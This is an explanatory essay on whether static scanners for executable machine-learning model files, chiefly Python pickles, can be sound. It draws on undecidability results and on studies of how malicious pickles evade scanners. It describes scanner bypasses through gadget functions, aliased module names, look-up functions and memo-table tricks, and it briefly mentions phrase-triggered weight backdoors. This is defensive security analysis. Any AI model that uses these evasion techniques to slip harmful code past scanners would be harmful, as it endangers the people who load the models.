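# Can static scanning of executable model files ever be sound?

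## What would a sound scan of a model file have to guarantee?

A trained machine-learning model is mostly numbers, called weights, plus a description of how to combine them. Training takes a lot of computing, so developers save the result to a file they can reload, and many publish that file. Hugging Face, the largest public site for exchanging models, hosted 2.7 million of them in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of the software that reads Python's pickle files. To use one of these models, a person downloads its file and runs a loader, the software that turns the bytes back into a working model.

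A model format counts as executable when loading a file can run operations or functions that the file's author chose. With some other formats, the loader does little more than copy numbers into memory. The main example of an executable format is pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites malicious pickle models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an outsider control of the machine.

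Hugging Face and others use static scanners, which check a file by reading it, without loading or running it. A "safe" verdict is a prediction about what will happen when somebody loads the file. Whether that prediction can always be right depends on what loading involves.

### Why PyTorch models are pickles

Pickle comes with Python and can save objects of classes that programmers define. *Never a dill moment*, a 2021 article from the security company Trail of Bits, adds that pickling lets developers stop and resume training and share trained models easily. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for developing neural networks, adopted pickle as the default for its save and load functions. A user can therefore save a tensor (an array of numbers), a dictionary of tensors, or a custom data structure containing tensors, as PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains. If PyTorch had chosen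 a format that stores only arrays, it would have needed its own encoding for everything else.

A current PyTorch file is a ZIP archive. The raw numbers make up most of its size and sit in separate entries. Another entry holds a pickle that records how to assemble them into the saved object. PyTorch recommends saving only the "state dict", a dictionary that maps each parameter's name to its tensor, rather than the whole model object, but this dictionary is also saved as a pickle.

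### What the pickle machine does

The comments in Python's source code define a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". The pickle machine is a small interpreter inside Python that keeps objects in a stack, where most instructions add or remove objects at the top, and a memo, a numbered store for objects that the file uses again. The machine has no loops or conditionals, and it runs each instruction once, in order.

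Python's source includes a self-test that shows how the machine processes a harmless file. The test saves a list that contains the same object twice. The object is an instance of the class `_Example` and has one attribute, `value`, equal to 42. The table shows the machine's steps in processing the file, leaving out the instructions that only copy something into the memo.

| Instruction | Effect | Stack afterwards |
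|---|---|---|
| MARK, LIST | push an empty list | [ ] |
| GLOBAL | import Python's standard object-rebuilding function by name | [ ], function |
| MARK, GLOBAL, GLOBAL, NONE, TUPLE | import the class `_Example` and Python's base class by name, push an empty value, bundle the three | [ ], function, arguments |
| REDUCE | call the function with the arguments, push the result | [ ], blank `_Example` |
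| MARK, DICT, UNICODE, INT, SETITEM | push a dictionary that pairs "value" with 42 | [ ], blank `_Example`, {value: 42} |
| BUILD | set the object's state from the dictionary | [ ], `_Example` with value 42 |
| APPEND | move the object into the list | [object] |
| GET, APPEND | fetch the same object from the memo and add it again | [object, object] |
| STOP | return the top of the stack | empty |

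Most of these steps push values or arrange them. The GLOBAL steps fetch whatever the file specifies by giving a module's name and the name of something inside it. REDUCE then calls what GLOBAL fetched. A callable is anything a Python program can call in this way, whether a function or a class. Python's *pickle* documentation warns that unpickling, by default, imports any class or function that it finds in the data.

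The file's author chooses what gets called. A class can define a special method, `__reduce__`, that returns a callable and its arguments; pickle writes both into the file, and the machine makes the call at load time. An attacker doesn't need to define a class, because the machine also accepts handwritten instructions. Honest files rely on the same mechanism. Kellas and colleagues sketch a library whose tensor class has the machine call the library's own weight-reading function with a file name as its argument. A malicious call differs only in the callable and arguments, so a scanner that flagged every REDUCE, the instruction that makes the call, would also flag ordinary models.

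A scan must also watch instructions other than REDUCE. Trail of Bits points out that GLOBAL can have effects by itself, because importing a module runs its top-level code. BUILD passes the saved state to the object's own state-setting method if its class has one, and that method can contain any code.

Up to version 2.2, Python's unpickling code checked whether certain callables were marked as safe. Version 2.3 removed the checks because, according to comments in Python's source, nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee that loading untrusted pickles was safe, and no use case justified doing it. SensePost's *Playing with Python Pickle #1* (2010), an early look at the format by security researchers, called the removal "particularly intriguing" because SensePost had been finding pickles in network caches that an outsider could overwrite. Machine learning later provided a use case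 on a much larger scale.

### Other executable formats

Pickle is the most permissive executable format, but there are several others. TorchScript, another PyTorch format, saves a model as a program that contains its methods as well as its parameters. SavedModel, the native format of Google's TensorFlow framework, stores a graph of operations that TensorFlow executes. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) classify it as allowing arbitrary code execution by design in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. Files from Keras, a programming interface closely tied to TensorFlow, can include Lambda layers, which wrap a developer's own Python expression. A file with a Lambda layer carries compiled Python code, which runs at load time if the user has turned off Keras's "safe mode".

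These formats differ in how much they let an attacker do. Kellas and colleagues describe SavedModel as open to abuse in specific settings and knew of no real attack that used it, whereas almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face were pickles. SafeTensors, a format from Hugging Face, lets an attacker do the least because it encodes only weight values, which leaves a loader very little to do.

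### Scanners and restricted loaders

*DITTO* (2026), a recent scanner design, divides the main defences against malicious pickles into two kinds by when they act. A static scanner analyses the file before anyone loads it. A restricted loader replaces the ordinary loader and checks each callable the file references during loading, stopping if one is not permitted. PyTorch's "weights-only" unpickler is the usual example of a restricted loader.

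Either tool needs a way to tell dangerous callables from harmless ones. A denylist blocks only callables listed as dangerous, so it lets through any that nobody has thought about. An allowlist blocks those too, because it lets through only callables listed as harmless.

Kellas and colleagues describe scanners as using denylists and restricted loaders as using allowlists. This fairly describes common practice, but a static scanner can use an allowlist too. For example, PyTorch ships a utility that disassembles a saved file without loading it and reports callables outside the weights-only allowlist. A scanner still has to work out in advance what the file will request, while a restricted loader checks each request as it arises and can stop there. According to PyTorch's documentation, its utility can miss classes that are created only during unpickling.

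### Sound, complete and useless

A scanner can be wrong in two ways. If it calls a harmful file safe, the error is a false negative; if it flags or blocks a harmless file, the error is a false positive. A sound scanner has no false negatives and a complete one has no false positives. In symbols, let S(F) mean that the scanner passes file F, and H(F) that F is harmful:

- Sound: for every file F, if S(F) then not H(F).
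- Complete: for every file F, if not H(F) then S(F).

This agrees with Bertrand Meyer's *Soundness and Completeness*, which defines soundness as rejecting all violations and completeness as accepting everything desirable. Meyer stresses that both depend on first deciding what counts as a violation. Suppose a program analyser wrongly reports that a piece of code can never run. If its job is to warn programmers about dead code, it has raised a false alarm and is incomplete. If its job is to delete dead code automatically, it has deleted code the program needed and is unsound.

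Partly for this reason, some writers use the terms the other way round. A coding standard from SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, calls a tool sound if it raises no false alarms and complete if it finds every violation. Smaragdakis (2016), a researcher in program analysis, observes that people who analyse programs by running them usually use "sound" to mean that every warning is real, while people who analyse programs by reading them mean that no bug is missed. The two usages are compatible because they apply to different claims. A tool that certifies files as harmless is a verifier, and it is sound if every file it certifies is harmless. If the same tool is treated as a detector of harmful files, this property is called completeness, because the tool catches every harmful file. In lecture slides, Smaragdakis summarises this as "a sound verifier is a complete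 bug finder". Comparing claims about scanners therefore requires knowing which convention a paper follows, since a vendor could truthfully advertise a scanner as "sound" in SEI's sense even if it misses most attacks.

Soundness in the verifier's sense is easy to achieve. A scanner that rejects every file is sound because it never marks any file as safe. In a collection of 1,000 models, 10 of them harmful, it would block all 10 along with the 990 harmless ones. Meyer makes the same point about a bank that prevents fraud by refusing every card payment. Meyer also observes that in practice, missing a real error is usually worse than raising a false alarm, but people stop using a tool that raises many false alarms.

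A slightly less drastic scanner could pass only pickles that never fetch a callable. The Trail of Bits article traces one such file, a short list of numbers and text in which every instruction pushes a value or combines values. There is a good case that this scanner is sound if the harm to prevent is running code chosen by the file's author. But it is nearly useless for PyTorch models, because even a plain state dict needs a few functions and classes to rebuild its tensors.

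A sound scanner can therefore exist, and the important question is how many harmless files it has to reject. PickleBall, a loader built by Kellas and colleagues, derives an allowlist for each machine-learning library from the library's source code. It refused 51 of 252 harmless models, about a fifth, and stopped all 84 malicious ones. The refusals measure its incompleteness on that collection. Stopping those 84 malicious files doesn't establish soundness, which is a claim about every file that anyone could write, including files designed with knowledge of the loader's rules. Kellas and colleagues accept this when they say that attackers would now have to depend on reusing code that the policy permits.

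### The guarantee: file, loader, environment

"Harmful" has so far stood in for something more exact. The same bytes can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so the guarantee has to mention the setting. Let F be the file, L the loader, E the environment (the Python version, the installed packages and the local modules on the machine where loading takes place) and A a list of forbidden actions. Then a sound scanner satisfies the following condition for every F:

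> If the scanner calls F safe, then loading F with L in E performs no action in A.

F has to cover everything the loader will read, including a pickle inside an archive. Python's loader stops at the end of the pickle and ignores any bytes after it, so the scanner must also use the same start and end points as the loader. *DITTO* reports that existing scanners can miss dangerous behaviour while they are still locating the pickle.

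The loader matters because loaders can treat the same file very differently. PyTorch has applied its weights-only restrictions by default since version 2.6, but before that, the same line of code ran the file without them. A setting on the user's machine can still turn the restrictions off unless the program explicitly requests them. Some libraries also turn them off. Kellas and colleagues found that flair, a text-processing library, disables the restricted loader because its models need callables outside the allowlist. Even "Python's pickle loader" is ambiguous, since Python has more than one implementation of pickle, and *PickleFuzzer* is a tool for finding inputs on which they disagree.

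The condition includes E because a pickle stores functions and classes only by name, so much of the code that will run is on the machine that loads the file, not in the file itself. The Python documentation presents this as a convenience, since programmers can fix a class and still load objects saved with the old version. PyTorch documents a harmless case in which the same description of a number type produces an object of one class under older versions of the numerical library NumPy and of a different class from version 1.25 onward. A scanner that reads only F must therefore state which loaders and environments its verdict covers. It cannot cover all of them, because on some machine a familiar name may refer to a local module that does anything.

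The list A must be more specific than "runs code", because the harmless `_Example` file runs code too. One workable choice is to forbid effects, such as starting another program, changing files or opening a network connection. Another is to forbid any call to a callable outside a fixed list, which is easier to check but only as good as that list. Whoever draws up A must also decide whether to include lesser harms. According to PyTorch, its weights-only loader does not guard against denial of service, such as a file that exhausts the machine's memory, and memory corruption might still be possible. A scanner could be sound with respect to code execution and still let both through.

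Many tools guarantee much less than this condition requires. Fickling, the pickle analyser that Trail of Bits released with its article, reported finding nothing overtly unsafe in the harmless list of numbers and text, but warned that the file "may still be unsafe". That warning is accurate, because a sound verdict of "safe" would need an argument that the file contains nothing unsafe, and a search that finds nothing doesn't provide one.

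The condition also covers only what happens during loading. A model can load without incident and misbehave later because of its weights. For example, someone may have trained it to give wrong answers whenever a particular phrase appears. No forbidden action occurs at load time, and the weights look like any others, so finding that kind of tampering is a problem about the model's behaviour and requires different methods. A change to the weights can still fall under the condition if code makes it during loading. Trail of Bits describes how code in a pickle could alter a model in this way, depending on the time of day or the name of the machine. A sound scanner whose list A forbids such changes would have to reject the file.

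## Does undecidability rule out a reliable scanner?

A sound scanner's guarantee has to hold for every file anyone could write, including files that make Python run a program while they load. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can predict what every program will do. This limit applies to pickle files too, so no scanner can be both sound and complete. But it doesn't rule out a sound scanner that also rejects some harmless files.

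### Programs that no procedure can predict

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program would eventually stop on a given input. A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some procedure always finishes with the right answer in every case. The halting problem is undecidable. To prove this, suppose a procedure D decides it. Then we can write a program G that reads the text of a program, uses D to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. G loops forever if D's answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When G receives its own text, D's answer is wrong either way, so D can't exist.

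Turing's original result, in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), was about printing rather than halting. He proved that no general procedure can tell whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. This is very close to a scanner's task of telling whether a file will ever perform a forbidden action.

Rice's *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953) extended the result from particular behaviours to all of them. In programmers' terms, Rice's theorem is that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. The theorem covers only what programs do, not their text. It is still easy to decide whether a file is longer than a megabyte or is a well-formed pickle.

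Rice's theorem concerns programs that produce sets of numbers. It applies to loading a model file if we number every possible action and treat each program as producing the numbers of the actions it performs. A program is harmless if its set contains no numbers from the list of forbidden actions. Some sets meet this condition and others don't, so by the theorem no procedure can decide for every program whether it is harmless. Rice adds that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", so the theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is harmless.

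The proof with G relies on a program that runs the scanner checking it, but the scanner's owner could keep it secret so that no file could run it. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) avoids this objection with a proof that involves no self-reference. It starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a polynomial equation such as x² − y² − z² − 1 = 0 has a solution in whole numbers. This one does (x = 1, y = z = 0), but by 1970 mathematicians had shown that no procedure can decide this for every polynomial equation.

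Brossard takes any behaviour, one program that has it and one that lacks it. For each equation, Brossard constructs two new programs that try candidate solutions one by one. If they find a solution, one starts to act like the program that has the behaviour and the other like the program that lacks it, so a correct decider would have to give them different verdicts. If the equation has no solution, both search forever and behave identically, so the verdicts would have to match. Anyone with a decider could therefore find out whether any equation has a solution by comparing the two verdicts, but no method can do this for every equation. Brossard checked the argument with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

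### Viruses that no detector catches exactly

Fred Cohen applied this reasoning to computer security. Cohen defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) imagines a detector D that always recognises a virus from its text, and then a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D answers "not a virus". Whichever answer D gives about this program is wrong.

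*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) argues that watching a program's behaviour instead of reading its text doesn't help, because viruses use the same system services as legitimate programs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets the definition of a virus, but only when given certain inputs. To predict when it will do so, a detector would have to judge those inputs by their text. Cohen therefore calls detection undecidable "both by a-priori and runtime analysis".

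Cohen still thought that somebody could design a detector for any particular virus. His example virus marks infected files by putting 1234567 on the first line, so a detector only has to look for that number. An attacker who knows this can change the number, and the defender can then write another detector. Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, showed that some viruses have no detector that never makes a mistake.

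Cohen showed that every detector misjudges some virus. Chess and White found a single virus that every detector misjudges, even if confusing it with another virus doesn't count as an error. Before spreading, this virus runs a subroutine on its own text. If the subroutine returns "true", the virus exits. Otherwise it replaces the subroutine with a random program and spreads. For any detector, one possible copy of the virus contains that detector as its subroutine. This copy spreads only if the detector fails to recognise it, so the detector is wrong either way.

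They don't think this matters much in practice. A detector could flag every program with the same structure as the virus, whatever the program's subroutine contains. It would then wrongly flag some programs that exit without spreading, but no user would object to losing those. The virus is undetectable only in the sense that no detector can catch all its copies without also flagging some programs that aren't viruses.

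### A pickle that is harmless only if a machine never halts

To apply this to model files, let the loader L be Python's ordinary pickle loader and the environment E a standard Python installation. For any machine M and input w, construct a file F(M, w) with two parts. The first makes Python simulate M on w, and the second performs a forbidden action. The pickle machine starts each instruction only when the one before has finished. If M halts on w, the simulation ends and loading continues to the forbidden action. If M never halts, loading hangs in the first part and never gets there. Therefore:

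> F(M, w) is harmful if and only if M halts on w.

A program can construct F(M, w) from M and w, so anyone with a scanner that was both sound and complete could solve the halting problem by scanning that file. "Safe" would mean that M runs forever on w, and "harmful" would mean that it halts. Since no procedure can solve the halting problem, no such scanner exists. Adding "never finishes loading" to the forbidden actions wouldn't help, because the scanner would then have to decide directly whether loading halts.

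*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies the same construction to programs in general and gives a concrete example. A short program checks each even number from 4 upward and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture has no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so no test run of realistic length will trigger the forbidden action. But proving the program harmless would prove the conjecture, which Pérez-Acle describes as an open problem.

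All this assumes that a pickle file can make Python simulate any machine. The pickle machine's own instructions are not enough for that.

### Where pickle gets its computing power

According to the comments in Python's source code, the pickle machine has no loops, conditionals, arithmetic or function calls. Most instructions can't call functions, but REDUCE in fact can. Since each instruction runs only once, a tool can list them all in a single pass, and Python includes functions that do this.

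If a pickle file never fetches a callable, loading it always ends, because it can't take more steps than the file has instructions. A scanner can therefore follow every step and work out the result. The file can't gain loops by rewriting itself during loading because, as Trail of Bits explains, the pickle machine keeps its instructions separate from the data it writes. People sometimes claim that the pickle machine alone is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. It is not, because some of those computations never end and the pickle machine alone always finishes.

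The pickle machine and the callables it can reach are together Turing-complete. Gilbert189 demonstrates this in *Pickle.loads is Turing complete* on Esolang, a wiki about unusual programming languages. The demonstration is a pickle that runs programs in a tiny language called Tip, using ordinary functions from Python's standard library for arithmetic and stepping through sequences.

A Tip program is a list of fractions, and its only memory is one whole number. At each step, the program divides this number by the length of the list and uses the remainder to select a fraction. It then multiplies the number in memory by that fraction and drops anything after the decimal point. In Gilbert189's version, the program stops when the number reaches 0.

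The sample program has six fractions, in positions 0 to 5: 1/4, 196,608, 16, 0, 3 and 16. It starts with the number 1. Dividing 1 by 6 leaves a remainder of 1, so the program multiplies the number by the fraction in position 1, giving 196,608. This is a multiple of 6, so the remainder is 0 and the program multiplies by 1/4. It does this repeatedly, reducing the number to 49,152, then 12,288, and eventually 3. The remainder is then 3, which selects the fraction 0, and the program stops after ten steps. This sample does nothing useful, but Tip is Turing-complete, so a suitable list of fractions can express any computation. The remainders determine which step comes next, and the number can grow to hold as much data as the computation needs.

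Running Tip still requires a loop. Gilbert189 builds one from iterators, objects that produce a series of values one at a time and only on request. Python has standard functions for building iterators, such as one that applies a function to each value in a series and one that repeats the same value forever. Gilbert189 combines these into an iterator that carries out one Tip step each time it produces a value. The pickle can assemble this iterator with a fixed number of calls, which run none of the Tip program. A final call then requests the first value for which the stored number is 0, and Python keeps producing values until it finds one. The pickle machine still carries out each instruction once, but the last call may never return.

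The last step of the reduction is to translate M and w into a Tip program and follow its final call with an instruction that performs a forbidden action. Keras files with Lambda layers don't need the Tip program when safe mode is off, because their compiled Python code can itself contain loops.

Attackers had already found the same kind of computational power in other software. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, an online catalogue of accidentally programmable systems, includes attacks that build a complete programming language from calls to functions in an existing software library, without running any of the attacker's own code. To predict the result in such cases, a scanner must read the list of calls correctly and also know what the called functions do, separately and in combination.

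The reduction therefore depends on the loader as well as the file. A restricted loader that refused Gilbert189's iterator functions would block this construction, though other permitted callables might allow a similar one. Cohen reached a similar conclusion about viruses in 1987. Cohen thought only a few kinds of system could resist them, including those that can't treat arbitrary data as a program. In systems between these and fully general ones, whether a virus can spread depends on which functions the system permits. No virus can spread if the only function displays a file on the screen, but Cohen didn't know whether any much more useful set of functions would be equally safe.

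### What a sound scanner can afford to reject

The theorems rule out a scanner that always gives a verdict and is both sound and complete. Chess and White list the ways a detector for all viruses can fail: it misses some infected programs, flags some clean ones, or sometimes never returns an answer. A scanner that flags some clean files can still be sound.

False positives sometimes do little harm. A scanner could reject every F(M, w) because it contains an instruction to perform a forbidden action, without checking whether loading ever reaches that instruction. If M runs forever, the rejection is a false positive, but the file would never finish loading, so nobody could have used it as a model.

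A sound scanner that always gives a verdict must also reject some harmless files that finish loading. For any such scanner, someone can write a file that runs the scanner on the file itself and performs a forbidden action only if the verdict is "safe". A verdict of "safe" would be a false negative, so the scanner must reject the file. The file then finishes loading without doing any harm, so the rejection is a false positive. Such a file must include a working copy of the scanner or be able to call one, and it has little in common with a file that rebuilds arrays of weights.

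Cohen also concluded that defenders would have to accept errors, since nobody can detect viruses precisely. He suggested defining suspicious activity in a way that a computer can check easily, even if this flags many harmless programs and misses some viruses. A sound scanner can use such a definition and accept the false alarms, but it must not miss any viruses.

### Evidence of harm and evidence of safety

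An observer can confirm that a file is harmful by running it in isolation and waiting for the forbidden action. The wait may be long, but it is finite for any harmful file, and nothing the file does later can undo the evidence. Rice's paper contains a general form of this result, in which a single procedure can confirm that a program produces a given number whenever it does.

Safety is different, because a file that has done no harm after a million steps might still do harm on the next one. Reading the file doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a procedure could confirm that F(M, w) is harmless whenever it is. We could then run this procedure and M at the same time. If M halts, we will see it halt, and if it doesn't, the procedure will eventually confirm that the file is harmless. This would solve the halting problem, so the procedure can't exist.

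Rice reached the same conclusion by considering a program that produces nothing. If this program has a behaviour that some other program lacks, no procedure can confirm that behaviour for every program that has it. Harmlessness is one such behaviour, because a program that does nothing performs no forbidden action.

Pérez-Acle describes the difference in terms of certificates, pieces of evidence that a computer can check in a finite time. A certificate that a program is harmful can simply be the number of steps after which it performs a forbidden action, because a checker can run the program for that many steps. But any system of certificates for harmlessness that never makes a mistake leaves out infinitely many harmless programs. If it left out only finitely many, its designers could add them and cover every harmless program, which is impossible.

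One of the missing programs searches for a certificate of its own harmlessness and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. A sound system can't contain that certificate, because finding it would make the program harmful. The search therefore never ends, so the program is harmless but has no certificate. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks certificates. The designers could add a special rule for it, but the improved system would leave out another program of the same kind.

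Both examples, the self-searching program and F(M, w) when M never halts, run forever. If a harmless file finishes loading, an observer can confirm that it was harmless by running it to the end in an isolated copy of the environment and recording what it does. The copy must match the real environment in every respect that affects loading, including the clock and any data received over a network. The observer must also be willing to wait without knowing whether loading will end.

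The limit also applies to scanners that make random choices. According to Pérez-Acle, anyone with a randomised checker that was right at least two-thirds of the time on every program could convert it into an ordinary checker that was always right, and such a checker can't exist. The limit applies to machine-learning scanners too, because they are also procedures.

### Time limits

People don't wait forever for a model to load, so suppose the loader stops after T steps. It is then decidable whether the file performs a forbidden action within T steps, because one can run it in isolation for T steps and check.

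Pérez-Acle shows that a scanner that only reads the file can't always get the right answer for every program sooner than running it would. The proof uses a program that runs the scanner on itself and then does the opposite of the scanner's verdict. If the verdict comes early enough, the program still has time to do this before step T. To be right about this program, the scanner must take roughly T steps, minus an allowance for the extra work of running one program inside another. Lengthening the program slightly is enough to handle a much larger T. A scanner that is always faster than running the file must therefore sometimes give a wrong verdict or none. It can still be sound if it rejects the file whenever it can't determine the answer.

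The limited memory of real computers also makes the problem decidable, but deciding it this way is no more practical. A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ different states. If it hasn't performed a forbidden action after 2ᵐ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same harmless cycle forever. With only 100 bits of memory, 2ᵐ is about 10³⁰ steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must take roughly this many steps on some programs.

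However, a scanner doesn't need to give a correct verdict on every possible program. Pérez-Acle observes that a gatekeeper only needs a decidable set of programs that includes everything it must let in and nothing harmful. The set can leave out other harmless programs. For model files, the set would have to include the models people want to use, and an allowlist is one way to define it.

The theorems of Rice and Cohen don't rule out such a set. Whether it exists depends on which callables the models need and what those callables can do, and finding that out requires studying the libraries' code. Kellas and colleagues did this for PickleBall, and the difficulties they report are unrelated to undecidability. Their analysis framework can't read some newer Python syntax or identify the attributes of classes written in C, and they expect that better engineering could fix both problems.

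## Can a list of dangerous functions be complete?

Most scanners look for callables already known to be dangerous rather than trying to establish which ones are harmless. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, relies mainly on a denylist of such callables. PickleScan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, combines a denylist with an allowlist and leaves the user to judge anything on neither list. A scanner that passes everything outside its denylist is sound only if the list is complete.

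No denylist of function names can be complete for every machine. This limit doesn't come from the halting problem, because a file can evade the list with a single call that finishes immediately.

### Why every list omits something

A pickle can name callables that have nothing to do with machine learning. If the user has installed a charting library, a model file can call that library's functions as easily as PyTorch's.

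Python itself has few functions whose whole purpose is to run code or commands, but library functions frequently wrap them, as Liu, Meng and colleagues point out in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. Suppose that a function *d* runs any command it receives, and that a library function *w* passes its own argument to *d*. Calling *w* then has the same effect as calling *d*, so *w* belongs on the denylist too, as does any function that passes its argument to *w*. Security researchers call such a function a gadget, meaning an ordinary library callable that an attacker can make do something harmful. A function that uses *d* is not a gadget if it always passes the same harmless command. The danger depends on whether the caller controls what reaches *d*, and the library's code determines that, not the pickle.

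For any finite denylist, anyone can also write a new package with one function that passes its argument to *d*, under a name that isn't on the list. The scanner accepts a file that calls this function, even though the file is harmful on every machine that has the package. Adding the new name gives a longer finite list, which another package can defeat in the same way.

The file contains only the function's name, and the code is somewhere else, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't let the scanner determine what the function does. A denylist with wildcards can cover infinitely many names, but package authors can choose almost any name. To be complete, the list would have to block every name that nobody has examined, which would make it an allowlist.

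### Which machines the list has to cover

The argument is weaker if the scanner's verdict covers only one fixed environment. Such an environment contains finitely many named callables, and auditors could in principle examine each one, although Liu and colleagues put the number of functions in Python's standard library and widely used third-party libraries in the tens of thousands. Rice's theorem also applies to auditors, since no procedure can decide for every function whether some argument makes it do harm. But they can add every function they can't show to be safe to the denylist.

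A denylist of every function not cleared as safe is complete, and it holds the same information as an allowlist of the cleared functions. But if a package upgrade adds a function, that function is on neither list, so the denylist lets it through and the allowlist blocks it.

If the verdict has to cover every published package, the number of callables is still finite on any given day but grows with each upload. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* describes a complete denylist as one covering virtually all existing Python libraries, "which is impossible in practice". To demonstrate this, the company uploaded a malicious test file to Hugging Face. The file used an undisclosed callable to replace the model with another one from the internet, and the site's scanners didn't flag it. Hugging Face has to consider a wide range of packages because it doesn't know which ones people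 who download a model have installed.

If the verdict has to cover all possible packages, including unpublished private code, the set of dangerous functions is infinite, so no finite list of names is enough.

Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker gains little by publishing a harmful package, because the victim must already have installed it and a lone model file can't trigger an installation. This is true only if the denylist covers every callable that can install something. AKAOMA's *mmaitre314 CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics*, a catalogue of flaws in PickleScan, records that versions before 0.0.21 didn't treat Python's own package installer as unsafe. A model could use it to fetch a malicious package during loading and still pass the scan. So even an audited environment stays unchanged only if the denylist blocks every callable that could change it. An attacker may also supply the harmful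 code alongside the model, as in *ShadowPickle* (2026), where the pickle only names a function in a separate local file.

### One function, several names

Listing a dangerous function's name doesn't always block the function. A Python module normally keeps a reference to each module it imports, so the same function can be reachable through several modules. Kellas and colleagues built a test model that passed two leading scanners by reaching forbidden callables through a module that the scanners permitted.

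PickleScan had a simpler problem of this kind. Up to version 0.0.30, it compared module names exactly, so a rule against a package didn't cover the modules inside it, according to GCVE's *PickleScan Bypasses Unsafe Globals Check Using Submodule Imports* (2025). The security company JFrog reports in *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) that PickleScan labelled a test file for this flaw "suspicious" instead of "dangerous". That label would still have warned a careful user, but a system that blocks only files labelled "dangerous" would have let the file through.

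Some functions take an object and a name, written as text, and return the part of the object with that name. A file can then import only this look-up function and include the dangerous function's name as ordinary text. Scanners flag Python's built-in look-up function, but Liu and colleagues found four library functions that do the same job and that none of the scanners they tested flagged.

In the attack that *DITTO* describes, even the import instruction doesn't contain the name. Pickle has instructions that refer to a callable by a number, which Python converts into a name using a table in memory. The file can change this table while it loads, so the name a number refers to depends on what the file did earlier. ModelScan passed two test files of this kind. PickleScan flagged both, but only because it didn't recognise the module that manages the table. It didn't identify the function the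 file would call, which a scanner can do only by following the changes to the table in order, as the loader would.

Blocking everything that could help a file reach a forbidden function would also block harmless models that use some of the same functions. *DITTO* examined 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found no malicious behaviour in any of them. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models that use Python's built-in look-up function to retrieve parts of the network during loading. All three scanners in the test flagged all 21. Whether the look-up function does harm depends on its arguments and on what the file does with the result. A list of names can't distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones, so its maintainers must either block the function and reject these models or allow it and let through attacks that use it.

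### Searching libraries for gadgets

Liu and colleagues built a program, PickleCloak, to find out how many gadgets the scanners had missed. They searched Python 3.10's standard library and three packages often installed on machines that load models, NumPy, SymPy (for symbolic mathematics) and Pandas (for tables of data). An attacker who uses gadgets from these libraries doesn't need to know much about the victim's machine.

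PickleCloak first splits each library into separate functions and discards those that don't call a known dangerous function. It then applies a form of data-flow analysis to each remaining function, drawing a graph of how data moves. If the function computes *b* from *a*, the graph has an arrow from *a* to *b*, and if it then passes *b* to another function *f*, the graph has an arrow from *b* to *f*. The function is a candidate if the arrows lead from its own parameters to the arguments that control the dangerous call. This analysis removed about three-quarters of the functions, as the table shows.

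| Library | Functions with a dangerous call | Candidates after data-flow analysis | Gadgets finally confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's standard library | 660 | 229 | 78 |
| NumPy | 521 | 148 | 34 |
| SymPy | 293 | 40 | 15 |
| Pandas | 311 | 30 | 8 |
| Total | 1,785 | 447 | 133 |

The last column adds up to 135 because two gadgets count under more than one type of harm.

A path in the graph doesn't prove that an attack works, since the function may check its input or require it in an unusual form. PickleCloak therefore gives each candidate's source code and data path to a language model, which writes a test attack. PickleCloak then runs the attack and checks whether it has the intended effect. If the attack fails, PickleCloak returns the error message to the language model for another attempt. There were 108 apparent successes, of which the researchers confirmed 104 by hand. They recovered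 16 more gadgets from the failed attempts and found another 13 by considering dangerous functions that the automatic search hadn't looked for.

Of the 133 gadgets, 68 let an attacker run arbitrary code. Most of the others read or write files. To test the scanners, the researchers put each gadget in a standard pickle file that every scanner could open. ModelScan flagged none of the 133 files, while PickleScan and Hugging Face's installation of it flagged about 2%. Protect AI's online scanner did best but still missed 89%.

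The researchers were looking for functions outside the existing denylists, so they left out the well-known ones that scanners do catch. The 89% is therefore not the share of all dangerous callables that the scanner misses. It does show that the gaps were numerous and in libraries many users have. Hugging Face's scanner also shows users the names of imports it can't classify, so users might still have seen the name of a gadget that "passed". Liu and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because harmless models often import unfamiliar functions too, which teaches users to ignore the list, and because many gadgets have innocent-looking names.

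PickleCloak's search was also incomplete. It examines one function at a time, so it can lose track of data that one function stores and another uses. The researchers checked 150 of the functions that its data-flow analysis had discarded and found 8 that looked exploitable. If that rate holds for all 1,338 discarded functions, about 70 more potential gadgets remain in these four libraries.

### What automated search does to the cost of an attack

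Before tools like PickleCloak, finding a new gadget meant reading library code by hand, and Liu and colleagues call an exhaustive manual search impractical. PickleCloak reduced most of the work to running a program and checking its output. It used DeepSeek-V3, a language model anyone can download, and small tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o gave comparable results. Both models are now old. The researchers have also published PickleCloak's code and the gadgets it found, so a new attacker doesn't have to build the search from scratch.

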